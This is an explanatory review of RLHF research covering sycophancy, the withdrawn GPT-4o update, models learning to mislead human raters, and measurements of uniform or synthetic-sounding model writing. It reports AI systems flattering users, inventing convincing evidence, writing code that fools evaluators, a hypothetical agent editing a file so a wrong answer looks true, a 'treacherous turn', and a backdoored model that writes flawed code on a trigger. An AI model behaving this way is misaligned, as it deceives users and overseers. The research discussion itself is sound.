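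Training can increase sycophancy when the penalty is weak, even if corrections score higher on average than agreeing answers. Suppose nine out of ten agreeing answers get a reward of 0 and the tenth gets 3, for an average of 0.3, while corrections still get 0.5. With a strong penalty, β = 4, agreement falls from 30 to 29.6 per cent. With β = 1, it rises to 43 per cent, because the exponential gives much more weight to the few agreeing answers with very high scores.

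Shapira and colleagues trace the reward back to raters' choices between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If the Bradley-Terry model fits those choices and there is unlimited data, the average reward is higher for agreement exactly when the average log odds of raters choosing agreement are positive. This average can be negative even if raters choose agreement most of the time. Suppose an agreeing answer beats each of nine ordinary corrections 60 per cent of the time, but loses to an excellent tenth one 99 per cent of the time. Raters choose agreement in most comparisons, yet the average log odds are −0.09, so the average reward is slightly higher for correction. Preference data that includes some very good corrections could therefore offset a slight preference for agreement.

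The researchers tested how often public reward models favour answers that agree with the user. They took factual questions and either added a user's mistaken suggestion or had the user challenge the model's answer by asking whether it was sure. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, increased sycophancy on these prompts as n grew and reduced it on the others.

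On most prompts, truthful answers received a higher reward. But a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than its supervised counterpart, which suggests that the improvements on those prompts did not make up for the damage on the rest.

The amplification can be avoided in principle. Shapira and colleagues show that subtracting the right amount from the reward for agreeing answers stops agreement from increasing while changing the ideal policy as little as possible. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0.5, the right amount is 0.5. But the penalty applies only to prompts where the user is wrong, so the developer has to identify those prompts and detect agreement reliably. Agreement is often implicit, and a policy could learn to hint at it in ways the detector misses.

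The researchers also conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, because that person may prefer an answer that confirms their own misconception. They did not test this, but chatbot users who give feedback are always judging answers to their own prompts.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

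The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably amplified the shift. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, by the software developer Simon Willison, quotes an earlier OpenAI statement that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

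OpenAI's new model did well on automatic evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. The user trial was unlikely to reveal the sycophancy because it measured the same kind of approval that the model had been trained to seek with the new reward.

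The update was misaligned by OpenAI's own standard. The company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones OpenAI wanted.

The episode does not show how much of the sycophancy came from users' ratings, because other things changed at the same time. Fortune also reports a hacker's claim that changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, could be the cause. OpenAI edited the system prompt to limit the damage before it restored the old version of the model. It has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when trials with users go well. It now plans to follow its written intentions when they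 conflict with users' immediate approval.

### Approval of wrong answers

People can also approve a wrong answer because they cannot tell it is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF makes this more common.

In their question-answering task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on demonstrations and then with PPO. They tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments in this task and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.

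In a second task, a model wrote programs. The researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. This experiment is not strictly RLHF, because the rule imitates raters but was not learned from their judgements.

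The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers to judge outputs for 250 questions per task, with a bonus for correct judgments. Readers had three minutes per question, although the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. None of them knew whether an output was produced before or after the reinforcement learning.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judgements that were mistaken | Wrong outputs that people approved |
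|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

In every case, people approved more outputs after the model was trained, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. With the task-specific reward model, the readers were wrong more than half the time. People did not put in less effort after training, since the readers still used the full three minutes and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs.

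The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. It also kept its arguments consistent, while the earlier model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so people relied more on their own tests, which its faulty programs often passed. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less.

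In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that the study used a normal RLHF setup. They inspected the code and found that the reward models never received the passage that a question was about, so these models could reward only persuasiveness, not correctness. The policy received fewer than 500 tokens of each passage. In about 87 per cent of cases, this excerpt lacked the information needed to determine the answer, so the policy could do little but guess and argue persuasively for its guess.

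They repeated the experiment that used the Chatbot Arena reward model, but gave both models the whole passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. The policy's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas the original policy's had stayed at around 50. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

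Wen and colleagues replied that the missing passages were intentional, because real raters with limited time cannot check long documents either. They also said they had never rewarded or demonstrated deception. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human judges and retested only one of the three setups.

The original figures are therefore good evidence that people can become worse at evaluating a model after it is trained against a judge that cannot check its claims, but weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The corrected experiment suggests that training for approval can greatly improve accuracy when both the judge and the model have the relevant information.

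### Premise 3: a reward model extends approval to new cases

A reward model scores far more answers than people could read, including answers to prompts unlike any that raters saw. InstructGPT's theories about why people should eat socks after meditating may be an example. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the model accepted false assumptions because few of its training prompts contained any, and believed that deliberately collecting such prompts could greatly reduce the problem. Such a gap is relatively easy to fix once someone notices it. Over-optimisation is harder to fix because the policy itself finds new answers that the reward model scores too highly.

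People who gave no feedback during training also use the trained model. InstructGPT's contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The customers who wrote most of the prompts were not representative either. For most of the project, OpenAI selected them from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which biased the group towards people in the employees' networks. People who would be affected by the model's outputs but didn't use it had no part in the process.

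Ouyang and colleagues kept the team of contractors small so that they could communicate closely with people who did the work full-time. This probably made the data more consistent, but a team of 40 can't represent everyone who will use a model. The researchers claimed only to have shown that RLHF can align a model with a particular group for a particular use, not that their contractors, their customers or they themselves were the right group.

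The reward model's success at predicting the preferences of raters it had not learned from is weak evidence that it would predict those of the wider public, because OpenAI had hired and instructed those raters too. By 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default personality could not suit them all.

Adapting the model to each user or group is one possible answer. But Ouyang and colleagues warned that a model built for one group might still affect everyone else. Adaptation may also encourage sycophancy. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect.

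### Premise 4: the model acquires the behaviour, not a skill at winning approval

A policy trained with RLHF might try to answer correctly, or it might give whatever answer a rater will approve. If raters can always spot mistakes, both policies give the same answers and earn the same reward. They differ only where raters can be fooled, and there the second policy earns more. RLHF therefore cannot favour the first policy by reward alone, and at best it leaves the second few opportunities to earn more.

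Helping raters check outputs reduces those opportunities. Researchers have tried splitting a task into parts that people can judge, generating tests for programs, having a model criticise an answer, and having two models debate it. Wen and colleagues note that most of this research has not measured whether such help exposes subtle, misleading errors. These errors matter most because raters can already deal with obvious ones on their own.

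Another approach is to look for misleading behaviour inside the model. Researchers at Anthropic had trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, to detect misbehaviour. It worked almost perfectly on a model that had been deliberately trained to write flawed code when a certain trigger appeared. Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own programming model and found that it did little better than chance at identifying incorrect programs. The probe may have failed because the model did not represent its programs as faulty. The model could have learned habits that produce convincing code without anything like an intention to deceive.

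Raters see less of what a model did when it works as an agent, taking many actions on a computer to complete a task. Suppose an agent answers a user's question incorrectly, then alters a file so that the answer appears to be true. A rater who reads the answer and checks the file will approve, and training will make both actions more likely. The longer an agent works, the more of its actions a rater has to take on trust. A rater who checks only the finished work cannot tell whether the agent stayed within its permissions or damaged something unrelated to the task.

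Developers therefore need to judge an agent's actions as well as its output. They can restrict what the agent can do, keep records it can't change, and have another model review those records or the agent's written reasoning. But if the reviewer's verdict becomes part of the reward, the policy can learn to satisfy the reviewer too.

Paul Christiano, who led the work on learning backflips from human choices, describes an even harder case, the "treacherous turn", in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). In this case, a system behaves well until it can do serious harm, then does it too quickly for anyone to stop it. Better raters would not help, because the system's earlier behaviour would have earned full approval. No experiment discussed here shows a language model doing this, but the possibility is a reason to doubt that approval during training can ever be sufficient evidence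 of how a highly capable system will behave.

### Did RLHF research help?

Christiano nevertheless stands by his reasons for working on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. In his view, the simplest plausible strategies for alignment involve people rating a system's actions, perhaps with help from AI, and training the system to take the actions they rate highly. He expects simple versions to run into difficulties and perhaps fail completely, partly because the consequences of an action are hard to evaluate. But nobody can test ways of helping raters until training on their judgements works. On this view, RLHF is worth studying because better methods will have to overcome its failures.

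Ouyang and colleagues make a similar case. They call RLHF a building block in several proposals for aligning systems more capable than people, and mention its use in summarising books, a task that is already hard for raters to judge. They accept that working on current models does not directly address problems that will arise only with superhuman ones, but it does let researchers find out quickly which methods work.

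Critics object that RLHF mainly made language models marketable. One commenter on Christiano's essay argues that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and so deserves most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. The commenter estimates that ChatGPT did as much for AI capabilities as an investment of about $10 billion, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. If more capable systems are dangerous, RLHF research may have brought on the danger faster than it produced ways to deal with it.

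Christiano had argued that RLHF was not very important commercially because imitation learning worked nearly as well. InstructGPT's results are evidence against this, since raters clearly preferred its answers to those of the supervised model. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers, investing in alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models. But the commenter overstates the case too. ChatGPT's training included demonstrations as well as RLHF, and it was free to use through a simple chat page. OpenAI had already been selling access to InstructGPT for most of a year, with far less excitement.

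Another reply in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* is that someone else would have developed RLHF anyway. John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, already specialised in reinforcement learning and would probably have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. This equally weakens the charge that safety researchers sped up the race and their claim to credit. If RLHF was coming regardless, the main value of their early start was extra time to work on its flaws. The commenter also concedes that most of the research meant to build on RLHF did not work very well with GPT-3.

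## What makes a model's writing sound synthetic, and how it is measured

A model can follow a prompt and get its facts right, yet still produce text that people call synthetic. They may mean that the text has a house style, a set of habits in vocabulary, grammar and layout that mark it as the work of a post-trained model. Or they may mean that the model overuses certain words or images, gives nearly the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt, or gives the same answer as other models. Writing can have any of these faults without the others, and researchers need different methods to detect them.

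### Telling the four apart

Two sentences can share a house style without sharing any striking word or image. Two invented examples are "The ferry crossed the harbour at dawn, offering commuters a moment of calm and reflection" and "The bakery reopened in March, bringing warmth and connection to the neighbourhood." Both end with a participial phrase containing a pair of abstract nouns.

Overuse can occur in plain prose. The sentence "Elias sold the boat because the engine was finished" is not odd by itself. The name becomes a fault only if the heroes of the model's next twenty sea stories are also called Elias, which someone who reads one story cannot know.

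Suppose ten people ask a chatbot to name their dog, and it answers "Biscuit" every time. Each answer is natural, but the model has no variety. If a second model always answers "Pepper" and a third always answers "Max", each model repeats itself but the three differ from one another. Conversely, three models might each choose evenly from the same ten names. Each would seem varied to its own users, but the three together would offer no more choice than one.

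To show that post-training caused any of these faults in a chatbot, researchers have to compare the post-trained model with the base model it came from. People use clichés too, and the base model may already have picked up the habit from its training text. Even if the two models differ, as with Olmo 3, human feedback is not necessarily the cause.

### Grammar that ignores the genre

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, measured house style mainly by counting grammatical features. They took 12,000 English texts, including academic writing, news, fiction, blogs, scripts and speech transcripts, and cut two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave each model the first passage, asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the result with the second passage, the human author's own continuation. The models were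 GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, each in a base version and a version post-trained to follow instructions. All six models produced usable text for 8,290 of the originals.

The researchers counted 66 features of vocabulary and grammar that the linguist Douglas Biber had used to describe how genres differ. GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as the human writers did. This sentence of its has two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 2.1 times as often, and the passive voice without a named agent about half as often. The post-trained Llama models also used far more participial clauses and nominalisations than people did, while the Llama base models stayed much closer to the human rates.

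Vocabulary showed the same split between post-trained and base models. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human authors and "tapestry" 155 times as often, and "tapestry" appeared in 23 per cent of its outputs. The larger post-trained Llama used "unease" 63 times as often and "palpable" 47 times as often. The base models had different oddities. For example, the smaller one used "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because a single output repeated the name 308 times.

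Reinhart and colleagues compared Llama 3 base models with their post-trained versions, but could not do the same for GPT-4o because OpenAI has not released its base model. The comparison is good evidence that post-training gave Llama much of its distinctive style. They could not tell which part of post-training was responsible because Meta had not documented the process in enough detail.

The test suits base models because it asks for a continuation. But the post-trained models were explicitly told to match the passage, and they wrote dense, noun-heavy prose even when the passage was informal speech. Their house style was therefore a failure to follow the prompt in this experiment. Words like "tapestry" and "palpable", which are unremarkable in a novel, stand out in a news report.

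The same tendency appears when people use a model to help them write. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), compared with essays people wrote alone, essays written with a model contained half as many pronouns, 14 per cent more nouns and 33 per cent more adjectives. Even when models were supposed to make minimal edits, they cut pronouns by 31 to 56 per cent, whereas people revising essays typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5 per cent. These figures compare models with people, not with base models.

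Human passages also differ from one another, and a measure of style should allow for that. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) takes the average difference between model text and human text on Biber's scales and divides it by the standard error of the differences between consecutive passages of human text. A model scores high only if its text differs from the human continuation by more than ordinary variation would explain.

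### "Delve" and other overused words

The best-known overused word is "delve". Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, looked for similar words in 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of mostly biomedical research. About 7,300 words had become significantly more common between 2020 and 2024. Many of these increases were easy to explain, such as that of "omicron", a coronavirus variant. Of the words with no such explanation, Juzek and Ward kept the 50 with the largest increases.

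An unexplained rise in a word's use does not prove that a chatbot was involved. "Mash" became ten times as common, although ChatGPT is not known to overuse it. Juzek and Ward therefore had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from its summaries. Of the 50 words, 21 were significantly more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscore".

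The researchers then looked for why ChatGPT overused the 21 words. The words were much rarer in other scientific abstracts, news text and Wikipedia than in ChatGPT's abstracts, so ChatGPT was probably not just reproducing word frequencies from its original training text. Another theory was that raters in countries such as Nigeria had passed on words common in their own English. A collection of texts from different varieties of English did not support this theory, though it had only about a million words for most varieties.

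Juzek and Ward could not examine a base version of ChatGPT, so they used the Llama 2 base model and Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had made from it with demonstrations and RLHF. They measured how well each model predicted the human and ChatGPT abstracts. A lower number means the model predicted the text better.

| Abstracts | Llama 2 base | Llama 2-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 1.616 | 1.051 |
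| Written by ChatGPT-3.5 | 1.633 | 0.886 |

ChatGPT's abstracts were very slightly harder for the base model to predict than the human ones, but clearly easier for Llama 2-Chat. This suggests that post-training moved Llama towards ChatGPT's kind of text. The comparison is indirect, because the researchers did not count the words in the two Llama models' own output, and ChatGPT's abstracts differ from human ones in many ways besides these 21 words.

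If raters caused the overuse of these words, people should prefer text that contains them. Juzek and Ward tested this online by showing participants pairs of abstracts of the same research, one with several of the words and one with none. The result was inconclusive, partly because of problems with the method, and they ran another experiment in 2025.

Models can also overuse ordinary phrases. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) counts "one of the most" 2,787 times in its larger collection of model text and 870 times in its larger collection of human text. It also finds that people use a wider range of words and phrases than models do. The paper compares model text only with human text.

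### Whether readers can tell

Programs can often recognise model text from its style. Reinhart and colleagues trained one to identify a passage's source from seven options, human writers and six models. It was right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for random guessing, and most of its mistakes were between two sizes of the same model. It misclassified 4.2 per cent of the models' passages as human and 9.8 per cent of the human passages as model-written.

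Classifiers that only had to separate human text from one model's text were usually 93 to 98 per cent accurate. A simpler kind of classifier did about as well on the post-trained models but was only about 75 per cent accurate on the Llama base models, which again suggests that post-training made the text easier to recognise. Accuracy dropped sharply on scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5, a model and a genre the classifiers had not been trained on.

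A language model's influence may be harder to detect in scientific writing than in other kinds. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that a statistical model using measures of style achieved an AUC of 0.65 on scientific text. This means that, given a random pair of texts, one written by a person and one modified by a language model, it would rank the modified text as the more likely to be modified 65 per cent of the time. Human scientific prose is already dense and formal, so a model's habits may stand out less.

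None of this shows how often a person would notice synthetic writing. A program can count 66 features over 500 words, which no reader does, but a reader may notice an empty argument that a program ignores. In Juzek and Ward's online study, participants seemed wary of abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence but did not react the same way to the other words, perhaps because they had learned to associate "delve" with ChatGPT. The researchers did not ask participants who had written each abstract, so the study does not measure how often people recognise model text.

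### Two ways to measure sameness

Measures of diversity compare several outputs for the same prompt. One word-based measure, distinct-2, divides the number of different two-word sequences in the outputs by the total number of two-word sequences. Suppose a model writes "Time is a river" and then "Time is a thief". Together they contain six two-word sequences. "Time is" and "is a" each occur twice, so only four are different, and distinct-2 is 4/6, or about 0.67.

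If the second output were "Hours flow like water" instead, all six sequences would be different and distinct-2 would be 1, the highest possible value. Both outputs would still use the same idea, but lexical measures do not detect that kind of repetition.

Researchers try to capture it with embedding-based measures. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a text, and the network learns to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Researchers usually compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, divided by the product of the lists' lengths. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

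Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose "Time is a river" has the embedding (3, 4), "Hours flow like water" has (4, 3) and "Time is a thief" has (5, 0). All three embeddings have length 5. The similarity of the two water metaphors is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / 25 = 0.96, while that of the river and the thief is (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) / 25 = 0.60. The measure now ranks the pairs as a reader would. But similarity also depends on topic, text length and tone, so to interpret a score such as 0.8, researchers need to know how similar two answers to the same prompt would be if they expressed different ideas or came from different people.

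### One model's answers to the same prompt

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) counted two answers as different only if someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so two stories with the same plot and different character names would count as one answer. They avoided both kinds of measure because each can treat a trivial rewording as a new answer. The researchers judged 1,100 pairs of outputs by this standard and trained a classifier on 1,000 of them to judge further pairs. On the remaining 100, the classifier agreed with the human labels 79 per cent of the time according to the main text and 71 per cent according to the appendix, so individual counts are rough.

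Researchers sampled ten answers at temperature 1 from each of 20 models, for 1,100 prompts that allow many good answers. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76 different answers out of ten and GPT-4o gave 2.88. Smaller models usually gave more; Google's Gemma 2 averaged 5.66 with 2 billion parameters and 3.03 with 27 billion. Variety alone is not much use, and the most varied model, a Llama with 1 billion parameters, scored lower than several less varied models once the researchers also considered the quality of each new answer.

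Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the prompts. Asked to name a dappled-grey filly living in the mountains, they suggested Jumpy, Maximus, Oolong, Winter, Teazle, Tony, Monte and Greg. The five GPT-4o answers printed in the paper contain three versions of "Silver Mist", plus "Luna Cascade" and "Luna Mist". When asked about the best car of 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers, while the eight people named eight different cars. People from one research group are probably less varied than the public, so the true gap may be wider.

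Repeating an answer is not always a fault. One person asked about cars ten times would also give the same answer each time, and a user may want a consistent recommendation. The models could also give other answers. When Zhang and colleagues kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one, three leading models became roughly as varied as the eight people. *NoveltyBench* did not compare any base model with its post-trained version, so it documents the lack of variety but does not show its cause.

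In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the base versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters to four post-trained versions of each, one from Meta and three from successive stages of the Tülu 3 recipe.

When prompted for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base models gave all eleven numbers roughly equally often. The post-trained models strongly favoured 7, and Meta's version gave it most of the time. The base models also gave 7 more often than any other number, so post-training seems to have magnified an existing bias, one that people share. When prompted for ten random numbers in a row, the base models most often produced sequences with three repeats, as a truly random process would. The post-trained models most often produced sequences with no repeats, which look more random to people but are less so.

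Being predictable is a disadvantage in some games. West and Potts had the models play rock paper scissors and a version of hide and seek in which the model hid. The opponent could see the probability of each move and chose the best reply to the most likely one. The scores are for the models with 70 billion parameters and give the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Player | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
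|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu, supervised fine-tuning | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu, then DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's post-trained version | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning alone accounts for about half of the full recipe's loss in hide and seek and about a third in rock paper scissors. Most of the rest came with DPO. None of these versions was trained by RLHF in the strict sense, since Meta combined supervised fine-tuning with DPO and with a method that keeps the best of several sampled answers. The results show an effect of post-training, including training on preference data, but not of reinforcement learning from human judgements. (Karouzos and colleagues have since followed diversity through the stages of Olmo 3.)

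Because games differ so much from prose, West and Potts also held a small poetry contest. The base model, Meta's version and the full Tülu model each wrote five four-line poems on each of four everyday subjects. People compared pairs of poems for originality, pleasantness or overall preference. A base-model poem won for originality on all four subjects but never won for pleasantness. The base model's winning poem about coffee begins "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine", while one by the Tülu model begins "Rich aroma fills the air". Preference rose with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) but had almost no relation to originality (−0.08). If raters generally choose this way, training on preference data would favor pleasant poems over original ones, but four contests are too few to show that they do.

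### The same names in story after story

Repetition of characters' names is easy to count. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) covers 44,782 stories from 20 models in English, Spanish, French and German. It measures the probability that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name. This probability is the sum, over all names, of c(c − 1) / (N(N − 1)), where c is the number of characters with a given name and N is the total number of characters.

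Suppose five characters are called Elara, Elara, Elara, Elias and Maya. Elara contributes 3 × 2 / (5 × 4), or 30 per cent, and the other names contribute nothing because each occurs once. This equals the share of possible pairs that match, which is three out of ten. When the models in the study chose names freely, the average was 7.3 per cent, the same as for a writer picking at random from about 14 names.

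Each model's most common name typically accounted for more than a fifth of its characters. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common names in all four languages, although the most common names differed between models. In French, 16.6 per cent of the characters were named Leo, compared with 0.7 per cent of births in the national register. The register is an imperfect standard because parents and novelists choose names for different reasons, but the difference is very large.

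Telling a model to avoid clichéd names did not help. Forbidding its 20 most common names reduced repetition, but the models began to overuse new ones. Gemma 3 named 44 characters Hemlock. In English, the share of characters with a name found in the US register fell from 52.2 to 20.2 per cent. The researchers did better with a method that has the model propose several sets of names and penalises names it has already used often, which cut repetition from 7.3 to 0.4 per cent.

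Three readers then compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced them. In six of the eight pairs where a majority agreed, they found the new method's names more natural, which could easily be chance. Readers of a single pair also cannot notice that a name recurs across thousands of stories. The "base" and "thinking" models in the study are the same models with reasoning switched off and on. The study did not compare base models with their post-trained versions.

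### Different models, similar answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar answers were within and across models. They chose 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and sampled 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail. In 79 per cent of cases, a single model's answers to a request had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

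Some answers matched word for word. When asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most of the metaphors were about rivers, and a smaller group were about weaving. Jiang and colleagues compared models with one another rather than with their own base models. They suggest that the models may share training data or have learned from one another's outputs, but they could not check this for proprietary models.

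*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) questions how much these similarities mean. Jiang and colleagues had given a reference point of 0.1 to 0.2, the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, though they say in the current version of their paper that this is not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed answers from 43 of the models and looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity between 0.70 and 0.72.

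So a similarity above 0.7 is weak evidence that two models had the same idea. Some of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues found remains, though. Even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61.2 per cent of all pairs in their original study scored above 0.8, compared with between 20 and 32 per cent of the pairs with different ideas. The river also dominated the 43 models' metaphors about time, appearing in 90.2 per cent of them, while weaving appeared in only 3.3 per cent. In a newer set of 15 models, 80.5 per cent of the metaphors used a river. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so it makes the problem look worse than it usually is.

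Nobody knows how often people would choose a river, one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out with a small pilot study of people recruited online, but discarded the results because they suspected most of the answers came from chatbots. Without human answers for comparison, the models' agreement could mean that they have lost variety or that they accurately reflect what people write.

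Models can share ideas and still differ in style. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) maps reviews by six models by similarity, and each model's reviews form a separate cluster. Jiang and colleagues' own data contain a similar sign. When they pooled 25 models' answers to one request and picked the 50 most alike, those 50 typically came from about eight models. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that they would come from about 22 models if the answers carried no trace of their source, and from only one if no model's answers overlapped with another's.

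### Where models match or exceed human variety

Post-training can also make a model more like people. In *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like*, Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen (2024) compared the original GPT-3 with two post-trained versions, one tuned on instructions and the other trained with RLHF. This is one of the few comparisons of a base model with its own post-trained versions that includes RLHF proper. They gave the models tests that psychologists use to study language, covering whether a verb agrees with its subject, whether a sentence sounds acceptable, and what is likely to happen in a described event.

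The RLHF version's answers were significantly closer to people's, and it made similar mistakes. The model also tended to be less certain where people disagreed, so in these tests human feedback did not simply make it settle on one answer. However, the tests measure judgements about language rather than prose writing. A model may correctly identify which sentences people find natural and still write in a style that few people use. Some of the improvement may also come from better prompt-following.

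Post-trained models do not always vary less than people. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested two Gemma and two Qwen models on opinion surveys and programming problems. For the surveys, they divided the rate at which two answers from a model would match by the rate at which two people's answers matched. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as people, and a ratio of 2 means its answers match twice as often. Three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth had a median ratio close to 1.

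On the programming problems, the researchers compared the structure of the models' programs with that of programs people had submitted. The ratio of model variety to human variety ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Gemma models' programs were less varied than the human ones, and both Qwen models' programs were more varied. Some of Qwen's extra variety may have come from mistakes, because the human programs had all been accepted as correct, while the models' programs only had to be valid Python. The study did not test prose. It also cannot show how post-training to follow instructions affected the models, because even its "base" models had already been through it.

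Further training on human answers can raise or lower a model's variety to bring it closer to the human level. After training on a small number of survey answers, one Qwen model at first became much less varied than people. With more than about 3,000 answers, the median ratio of model variety to human variety was within 10 per cent of 1 for every model on every survey. On the programming problems, training also moved this ratio closer to 1, both for the Qwen models, which had been too varied, and for the Gemma models, which had been too repetitive.

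## Why preference training makes writing more uniform

Post-trained models tend to write in a similar style and to give less varied answers than their base models. Researchers call a severe loss of variety "mode collapse", where a mode is a kind of answer that the model gives especially often. Raters may favour familiar text or particular words, and the training objective may amplify these preferences. A model may also have lost variety earlier, when it learned to imitate example answers, and a habit rewarded in one kind of conversation can spread to others. These explanations are compatible, but they differ on when a model loses variety and what it repeats.

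### A taste for familiar text

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the uniformity starts with raters' preferences. Psychologists have found that people come to like things they meet often, and judge text to be truer and better when it is easy to read. Raters should therefore tend to choose the more conventional of two answers, which the paper calls typicality bias. It argues that this bias would narrow a model's output even if the reward model and the training algorithm worked perfectly.

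They looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each answer for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness score, and measured how probable two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, found each answer. They then fitted this equation:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α ln π_ref(y|x) + noise

Here r_true is how well the answer does the task, and α measures how much raters reward an answer just for being probable. Without typicality bias, α would be zero. The estimates of α were 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM.

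The ideal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β). If the reward contains α ln π_ref(y), this factor contains π_ref(y) raised to the power α/β, and the ideal policy becomes

π*(y) = π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. When several answers do the task equally well, the exponential is the same for all of them, and the power alone determines how their relative probabilities change.

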